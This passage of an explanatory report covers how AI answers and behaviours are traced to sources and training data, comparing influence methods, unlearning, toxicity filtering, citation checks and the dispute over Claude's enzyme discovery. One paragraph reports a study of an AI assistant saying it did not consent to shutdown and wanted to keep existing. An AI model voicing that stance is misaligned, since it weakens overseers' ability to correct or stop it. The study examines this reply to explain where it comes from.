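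A third kind provides one step of an inference. For the claim that Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema was a native speaker of Dutch, TrackStar returned a page that gives his birthplace as Amsterdam. A strict judge would reject this as support, though many readers would accept it as a reason to believe the claim.

Some results are noise. For the claim that Cadillac was formed in Detroit, the top passage advertised a podcast about comics and 1990s nostalgia. Very repetitive pages also rank too high, because a document's gradient is a sum over all its tokens. A page that repeated "Sorry, this entry is only available in English" many times was among the top results for the answer "English".

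When a model gives a wrong answer, there is often no page teaching the false claim for a developer to find and delete. Chang and colleagues also searched for the sources of the model's 1,592 incorrect answers. For 28.5% of them, at least one of the top ten passages stated the model's answer. Many of these answers turned out to be acceptable, such as "actor" for Ricky Gervais, whom the dataset lists only as a comedian. Most of the other passages were partial matches, which suggests that the model had guessed.

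Influence and support match more closely as models improve. TrackStar ranked supporting passages higher for the 8-billion-parameter model than for the two smaller ones, and higher late in training than early. Larger models apparently rely more on text that states the fact and less on associations between names. But influence and support still differed even for the largest model. Very common facts also went against the trend, with fewer of the top passages stating the fact when its two names appeared together more than 10,000 times. One explanation is that the model learned such facts early, so their gradients were very small by the end of training. The Space Needle claim could well be one of these very common facts.

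### From 300 candidates to 19.6 million

Fact tracing is the task of finding the training examples that taught a model a fact. The term comes from Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*. To know the true sources in advance, they looked for facts that a model did not know and tuned it on sentences that stated them. Scoring every sentence was too slow, so for each question they gave each method a short list containing the true sources and 300 distractors: the 100 best keyword matches, 100 random examples with the same answer, and 100 other random examples.

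Even on these short lists, BM25 beat every influence method on real facts. Akyürek and colleagues suspected that the test favored BM25, since the questions shared words with their sources and the model might already have partly known the facts. They therefore made up 5,000 entities and varied how the training examples referred to them. On these invented facts, the model-based methods at their best scored well above BM25. BM25's lead in the later C4 test may also come partly from questions repeating the names in the source.

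TRAK had an average reciprocal rank of 0.401 with 300 distractors for each question, but this fell to 0.001 when Chang and colleagues had it search all 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences. The short lists had hidden this weakness. If a method badly overrates one irrelevant sentence in 10,000, a list of 300 will usually contain none of those sentences, but the full collection will contain about 2,000.

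Two weaknesses in TRAK also contribute to the result, along with the number of candidates. First, TRAK adjusts each influence score by how confidently the model predicts the text, but it uses one average adjustment for the whole example. In a separate comparison, adjusting for each token instead raised the evaluation score from 0.001 to 0.122. Second, TRAK doesn't divide by the length of the gradient. Both weaknesses were present in the small test but did little visible harm there.

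*FASTTRACK* (Chen, Kang and colleagues, 2024) uses no gradients. It sorts the training text into clusters by meaning, then has a language model judge whether the examples in the relevant clusters support the fact. On 100 questions and 10,000 candidates, it scored 0.72 on F1, which combines the share of retrieved examples that are correct with the share of correct examples retrieved. BM25 scored 0.40 and TracIn 0.02. However, *FASTTRACK* achieved this by redefining fact tracing as a search for supporting text. It would return the same documents for any model trained on the corpus, so it performs corroborative attribution on training data.

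### From facts to abilities

Searching for supporting text is little use for explaining behavior that no document states outright. The 2023 study *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* examined an AI assistant's reply that it did not consent to being shut down and would prefer to continue existing. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages only shared words with the reply. One was a news report about an Israeli government that had "no right to continue existing". For a model with 52 billion parameters, the top passage came from a science-fiction story in which the spaceship computer Hal asks why its crew has to leave. Another influential passage described a man close to death in a desert.

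This fits the later finding about facts, since in both cases the larger model depended less on shared words and more on shared meaning. Even for the larger model, though, influence dropped almost to zero when the key phrases of a passage appeared in the opposite order. The study also found that influence was spread over many passages, so typical behavior did not seem to come from memorizing a few of them. The researchers could search only a fraction of the pretraining data and probably missed some passages with even more influence.

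In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis and colleagues (2024) applied similar methods to reasoning. They found that answers to factual questions depended on relatively few documents, while answers that required reasoning drew on a broader range. Their explanation is that a model learns procedures for solving a kind of problem from many examples. They studied fewer than 100 answers and a small sample of the corpus.

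A ranking of individual documents is hard to interpret when thousands of them each contribute a little. In *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) instead averaged the scores over kinds of text. They used software to sort OLMo 3's web documents into 24 topics and 24 formats, giving 576 combinations such as "social life" in a question-and-answer forum. They then used TrackStar to score up to 10,000 documents from each combination, 5.68 million in total, against four multiple-choice tests. The tests covered everyday social reasoning, science reasoning, knowledge of the social sciences, and knowledge of science and mathematics.

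Across the 576 combinations, the social reasoning test's pattern of influence had a correlation of at most 0.22 with any other test's pattern, while the other three tests' patterns had correlations of 0.76 to 0.86 with one another. Documentation and academic writing helped with those three tests, while customer support pages, question-and-answer forums and literature helped with social reasoning. Customer support pages about literature had the highest score for social reasoning. These pages contain a lot of dialogue and words such as "I" and "you", so their style may matter more than their subject.

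To check the scores, the researchers made the model unlearn selected documents, by tuning it to predict them worse while trying to preserve its other abilities. For each topic, they compared unlearning the most influential documents with unlearning random ones on the same topic. HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara* (2026), the study's data page, gives the numbers as 200 influential documents and 1,000 random ones, which makes the comparison a demanding one. The project page for the conference version, *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (2026), reports how much more accuracy the model lost in the first case:

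| Test | Median extra loss of accuracy (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Social reasoning | 1.60 | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| Science and mathematics knowledge | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| Social science knowledge | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| Science reasoning | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

The scores clearly passed for one of the four tests. For science reasoning, unlearning the documents scored as important did slightly less damage than unlearning random ones. The positive result is also limited, because making a trained model forget a document is different from never training it on that document.

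The project took about 37,000 GPU-hours, including sorting the documents and the unlearning runs, or more than four years on one GPU. Even so, the gradients covered only 0.4% of the corpus's unique documents.

### Deleting the highest-scoring documents

If influence scores identify the cause of a behavior, deleting the highest-scoring documents and retraining should weaken that behavior. Coalson and colleagues tested this with toxic language. They trained a 160-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of web text and used EK-FAC to score each document's influence on a set of toxic sentences. Retraining without the highest-scoring 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%.

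They suggest two reasons. First, high-scoring documents contained many ordinary words and punctuation marks that make any sentence more likely, toxic or not. Second, as mentioned earlier, many of these documents were mostly harmless text with a few toxic words.

The improved method scores each token by subtracting its influence on harmless sentences from its influence on toxic ones. It favors documents with many high-scoring tokens, and also selects the tokens immediately before and after each one it picks. It selects at most 2% of the training text. The table gives the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations was toxic.

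| Change to the training of the 160-million-parameter model | Prompts with a toxic continuation |
|---|---|
| None | 56% |
| Remove documents containing banned words | 39% |
| Remove documents that a toxicity classifier flags | 30% |
| Penalize the tokens selected by influence | 5% |

The large improvement doesn't come from token scores alone, because Coalson and colleagues changed both the unit of text and what they did with it. Instead of deleting the selected tokens, they trained the model to make them less likely, which is a stronger intervention than deletion. In a model with a billion parameters, this penalty also raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, from 18.7 to 22.2.

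An experiment by Quirke and colleagues separates the two changes better, because it only removed tokens. They tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on text related to hazardous biology and used MAGIC to score each token. Retraining without the top-scoring 10% of tokens raised the model's loss on a biosecurity test by 0.062, while removing a random 10% raised it by 0.003. So deleting individual tokens can work, at least with a very accurate method and a tuning set of 130 million tokens, but nobody has shown this for a full pretraining corpus.

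Coalson and colleagues found that the results changed little when they selected tokens using a different model from the one they were training, and the smallest model often did about as well as the largest. For a broad trait such as toxicity, a developer may therefore be able to save money by using gradients from a smaller model. This is less likely to work for a specific fact, which a small model may never have learned.

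### What each kind of evidence allows

In their 2026 position paper, *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin and colleagues list five questions about training data and the evidence needed to answer each. Evidence that answers one of these questions does not settle the others.

| Question | Evidence needed | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Which data contributed? | Influence scores, with a statement of what behavior and what change to the data they refer to | Whether the same data would be useful in future training |
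| What might explain the contribution? | A reading of the top documents that considers rival explanations | Whether the model really depends on the pattern that the reader noticed |
| Does the pattern hold elsewhere? | Correct predictions about cases not used to find it | What would happen if someone changed the training data |
| Does changing the data help? | A controlled comparison that also measures side effects | Whether the explanation was right, and whether the change would work on another model |
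| How does the data shape the model's internal processing? | A separately tested account linking the data, the model's internal activity and its behavior | Which data to use next |

A list of documents from TrackStar answers only the first question, and only for the change whose effect the scores estimate. Removing a document, giving it slightly more weight and replacing it with something else are different changes, and an estimate for one may be wrong for another. The single-step test measures the effect of training on a passage once more, so it can't show that the model would have answered differently without that passage.

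The finding about customer support pages and social reasoning belongs mostly in the second row, because it is a pattern someone noticed in the scores. Dialogue, short documents or an error in the sorting software could each explain it. The unlearning test adds some evidence for the fourth row, but Matlin and colleagues now describe unlearning as an imperfect substitute for retraining, since suppressed behavior can return when the model later trains on unrelated facts. They would use it only to decide which changes to test properly.

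The toxicity study goes further, because Coalson and colleagues retrained their models and found that penalizing the selected tokens reduced toxic output. But they selected and penalized tokens within the same sample of web text, so the study doesn't show that the method would find the right tokens in a new corpus. It also doesn't show whether a simple classifier that flags individual tokens would work as well with much less computation.

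## Choosing and combining the checks

The right check depends on what someone will do with the result. Readers need to know whether a claim is true before they rely on it, but a developer deciding what to delete needs to know where the claim came from. Some work needs both kinds of check. For a model-drafted legal document, Worledge and colleagues want sources showing that it follows local law, as well as the training documents its concepts came from.

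| Check | Question answered | Access needed | Cost | Typical error | What a pass does not show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge model reads the cited page | Does the page support the claim? | The answer and the page | One short model call per claim | A good judge misses about a fifth of unsupported claims and rejects 10–20% of supported ones | That the claim is true, or that the model used the page |
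| Outside search | Is the claim true? | The web or a trusted collection | $0.07–$0.49 per short biography, $0.30–$1.16 per research claim | 11–22% of verdicts are wrong | That the cited page supports the claim |
| Link or reference lookup | Does the source exist? | The reference | A few lookups per reference | The tool cannot classify 10–20% of links | That the source supports the claim |
| Deleting retrieved text | Did the text affect the answer? | The full input and the model's probabilities | About 32 runs per answer | Misses duplicated sources and facts the model already knows | That the text is correct |
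| Replacing a fact in the retrieved text | Did the fact come from the documents? | The full input | One extra run per fact | The model may reject an implausible replacement | That the fact came from the cited document |
| Retraining without some tuning examples | Did those examples cause the behavior? | The tuning data and the model before tuning | At least two tuning runs, including a control | Other examples can teach the same behavior | That the examples state the claim |
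| Text search of the training data | Does the same wording occur there? | An index of the data | About 5 seconds per answer, after building an index | Misses paraphrases and matches stock phrases | That the model learned the claim there |
| Influence scores | Which documents made the answer more likely? | The training data and the model's gradients | One comparison per answer, after computing a gradient for every document | Irrelevant documents can rank near the top | That the documents state the claim, or that deleting them would change the answer |

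### A reader with only the answer

A reader should start with the claim that would do the most harm if it were wrong, open its citation and look for a passage that supports it. If the cited page is the authority, such as an airline's page on its own baggage rules, a supporting passage is usually enough. Otherwise the reader should search for other sources, leaving the claimed answer out of the query. This search is also worth doing when the cited page doesn't support the claim, because the claim may still be true. Asking the assistant whether it used the page is little better than guessing.

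Most readers probably run none of these checks. In *Google users are less likely to click on links...* (2025), the Pew Research Center analyzed the web browsing of 900 US adults during March 2025. They clicked a source link in Google's AI summary on only 1% of visits to pages that had one. Many of those searches were presumably for trivial facts, so people who ask for a long research report may open its sources more often.

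Citations seem to raise trust even when nobody has checked them. Silvello cites *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (Ding et al., 2025) as evidence that users trust answers with citations too much. In this experiment, participants saw chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations, some of which were random. They trusted answers with citations more, even random ones. Participants who checked the citations reported less trust, perhaps because checking exposed bad ones. But participants chose whether to check, and those who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to do so.

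An unsupported citation can do more harm than no citation, because it makes readers more confident without making the answer more accurate. A company should check citations before showing them to readers. It can also show the supporting sentence beside each claim, since shorter citations cut checking time by more than half in the experiment described earlier.

### A company running a retrieval system

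The company should first save what later checks need: the question, every retrieved document, the exact excerpts given to the model, and the answer. Web pages change, so it should save the version that the model received. Ordinary activity logs are not enough. Rasheed and colleagues point out that these logs record which searches an agent ran and which papers it opened, but not which evidence supports each claim. They propose measuring how completely a system links its claims to evidence, whether those links are sound, whether it discloses conflicting evidence, and how much effort an audit takes.

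With those records, the company can judge whether every claim is supported, check the doubtful ones against outside sources, and test a small random sample to see whether the model used its documents. It should trace training data only for errors that recur.

A hypothetical service produces answers containing 8,000 claims a day, and the cited pages support 95% of them. Its judge has the same error rates as in the earlier batch of 1,000 claims, so it flags 13.5%, or 1,080, and the service sends these to outside search. The service also runs the sentence-deletion test on a random 1% of all claims, or 80, using 32 runs for each and 2,560 in total.

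The search price below is the $1.16 per claim that Huang and colleagues measured in 2026. The other prices assume that models cost $1 per million tokens read, that the judge reads 2,000 tokens per claim, and that each deletion run reads 5,000. The judge's one-word verdicts add almost nothing to the price.

| Step | Claims per day | Calculation | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge support | 8,000 | 16 million tokens at $1 per million | $16 |
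| Search outside sources | 1,080 | 1,080 × $1.16 | $1,253 |
| Delete retrieved text | 80 | 12.8 million tokens at $1 per million | $13 |
| Total | | | $1,282 |

This comes to about $1.60 per answer if each answer contains ten claims. Outside search accounts for 98% of the total, so doubling the price of tokens would add only $29 a day. Searching for claims in groups of five, at $0.30 per claim, would cut the search bill to $324 a day, but Huang and colleagues measured that price on related claims, and flagged claims from different answers may be unrelated. Having people review the flagged claims instead would take 36 hours of work a day, at two minutes per claim.

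The judge's false alarms affect the daily total much more than its price does. Of the 1,080 flags, 760 are for supported claims. If the judge passed 95% of supported claims instead of 90%, and still caught 80% of the unsupported ones, it would flag 700 claims, and the daily total would fall from $1,282 to $841. The company could pay nearly 30 times as much for such a judge and still break even. A less expensive option would be for a second, better judge to recheck only the flagged claims before the search. At ten times the token price, this would add about $22 a day, although the second judge would also wrongly clear some unsupported claims.

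The plan searches outside sources only for claims that the judge flags, so it misses false claims copied accurately from a web page, which the judge passes. It also misses the 80 unsupported claims among the 6,920 that the judge passed. Checking a random 1% of the passed claims against outside sources would cost another $80 a day and give some idea of how many are false. I think this check is necessary, particularly for a service that searches the open web.

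The company can learn little about the whole service from one day of deletion tests. If the cited document had no measurable effect on 8 of the 80 claims tested that day, the true rate could be from about 5% to 19%. After 30 days at the same rate, the range would narrow to about 9% to 11%. The company could save runs by testing every claim in eight answers instead of 80 claims from many answers, since one set of deletions serves a whole answer. But this would save less than $12 a day and make the estimate less reliable, because claims in the same answer often fail together.

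Even if a deletion has no effect, the model may still have used the document, for the reasons given earlier. For claims that contain a number, the fact-replacement test takes little effort and gives a clearer result than deletion.

### A developer holding the training data

Finding an error's origin is worthwhile only if it would change what the developer does next. A developer can often fix a wrong answer by correcting a retrieved document or changing an instruction, without knowing where the model learned the error. But Worledge and colleagues note that checking facts against outside sources is of limited help in correcting the model itself. If the same false claim keeps appearing in answers to differently worded questions, even when the retrieved documents are correct, the developer has reason to examine the training data.

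The developer should start by asking the question again without the retrieved documents. If the error disappears, the fault is probably in retrieval or in how the model handles the documents. If it remains, the developer should put the same question to the model as it was before tuning. If only the tuned model makes the error, it is worth searching the tuning data and retraining without the suspected examples. If the earlier model makes it too, it is worth running a text search of the pretraining data.

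Influence scores come last because they are expensive. By the earlier estimate, scoring all of OLMo 2's training data with a model of about a billion parameters would take roughly 670,000 GPU-hours. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $2 million, more than the hypothetical service would spend on daily checks in four years. Using the 160-million-parameter model and lower-precision arithmetic would reduce the cost to about $100,000. Either way, the developer should test the highest-ranked documents by retraining, perhaps on a smaller model.

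A company that rents a closed model can't do this tracing itself, but it can send the developer examples of a recurring error.

### When the checks disagree

Checks that measure different things can give different results without any of them being wrong. Averaging the results into one score hides what needs fixing, so a checker should record support, truth, use and origin separately.

An answer is **supported but false** when it accurately cites a source that is wrong, as with the invented hot dog championship. The company should withdraw or correct the answer, then remove the source from its collection or mark it as unreliable, and find other answers that relied on it. It should then run the question again. If the false claim remains, the model may have learned it in training or found it in another document.

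When a claim is true but the cited page doesn't support it, the reader can keep the claim but needs a different citation. The company should still count the original citation as a failure, because a reader who opened it would have found no support. It should also check whether the system had retrieved a supporting page, to tell whether the citing or the search failed.

**If an answer matches a training document with a low influence score**, the developer should not describe that document as the cause, but influence scores are too imprecise to rule it out. Worledge and colleagues suggest that one possible test for memorization is whether an exact match is also highly influential. To check whether the answer reproduces someone's protected text, the developer should examine any long, distinctive match, whatever its influence score. To remove a false claim, the developer should look for other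 documents that make the claim and test deleting them together.

Deleting a document may change the answer even though the document doesn't state the claim. In that case, the model used the document but may have misread it or combined it with something else. The company should read the document alongside the others in the input before deciding which happened.

### The dispute over a CRISPR-like enzyme

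On September 23, 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude models had found a previously unknown enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) credits Claude with the discovery, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The system, called ART, consists of an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, a neighboring gene, and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. The repeats resemble those of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a well-known gene-editing tool, but ART's function is still unknown. Earlier studies had identified the enzyme, but Anthropic says Claude appears to be the first to notice the other two parts.

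Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) summarizes what Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist who did his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, told The New York Times. Mestre said that he first came across the enzymes in 2022, and that his group had already known about the repeats for more than a year but had not published. The group's members regularly used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and shared unpublished information with it. Mestre was concerned that Anthropic had used this information to train later models.

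In October, Mestre told CNN that the result was "essentially the same finding" (Hunt, 2026, *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), he does not allege that Anthropic deliberately took his work, and says he cannot demonstrate it. He thinks the search more likely depended on much more prior knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" implies.

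Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work describing ART, that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts", and that its molecular biology team has no access to them. Outsiders cannot check these statements, but if they are correct, they rule out the most direct route from Mestre's conversations to the model. The idea could still have reached the model or the scientists in other ways. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told The New York Times that "many of us know about these systems", so it may have circulated in talks, papers or conversations unrelated to Mestre's account.

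The best public evidence for independent discovery is in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, an Anthropic technical report by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues. The researchers say transcripts of the search show Claude recognizing the unusual repeats while examining the DNA directly. They link this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. A newspaper account by 张 (2026), *AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统*, gives the same order of events, in which one agent noticed the repeats, then compared them with known families and searched the literature.

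So the agent plausibly needed no description of ART, because the repeats were visible in the data. But a model that had read about such repeats might have recognized them more readily, and its transcript could look the same. All six of the report's authors also work for Anthropic.

The accounts of human involvement differ slightly. Anthropic's announcement limits it to the first prompt and the laboratory work. Bot Mutiny quotes the technical report as describing a search "without human intervention", followed by a phase in which "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". If that is right, Claude flagged ART before the scientists took charge of the analysis. But they had chosen the family of enzymes to search, and the public evidence doesn't show how many other prompts or searches they had tried.

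Four kinds of record would separate the possible explanations:

| Explanation | Records to examine | Evidence that would favor it |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the group's work | The model's training data, the dates of the group's uploads, and the data-use settings on its accounts at the time | Distinctive sentences, names or DNA sequences from the drafts in the training data |
| Information in the input | The full prompt, the files and database notes given to the agents, and every page they opened, with times | A description of the repeats that an agent read before reporting them |
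| Human direction | Earlier prompts, abandoned searches, and the scientists' messages and notes | Prompts that pointed toward these viruses or toward repeats, or scientists who already knew of the system |
| Independent discovery | Complete transcripts, and repeated searches using a model whose training ended before the group shared its work | The older model finds the same repeats from the same DNA data |

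Searching the training data would be unusually informative here because the group privately called the enzymes "jumbotrons", which should help to distinguish its drafts from other writing on the subject. An independent examiner could run the search without publishing the drafts or Anthropic's data. A draft found in the data would contradict Anthropic's denial if it came from a Claude conversation, but its presence would not by itself prove that it led to the discovery. Finding no drafts would be strong evidence against direct training on them, though the search could miss a reworded version.

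Repeating the search with an older model would test whether the drafts were necessary. If that model found ART from the same prompt and data, the discovery could have happened without them. A failure would be ambiguous, because an older model may be less capable. The examiner would also need to run each model several times, since one success among 950 agents could be luck.

Claude may have been trained on Mestre's conversations, but no public evidence confirms it, and Mestre himself now considers another explanation more likely. It is harder to judge how much the scientists' own knowledge shaped the search without their earlier prompts and notes. To find out who noticed the repeats first, someone would have to compare the group's dated drafts with Anthropic's transcripts, since none of the other records would settle it. The drafts could show that the group was first even if Claude found the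 system independently.
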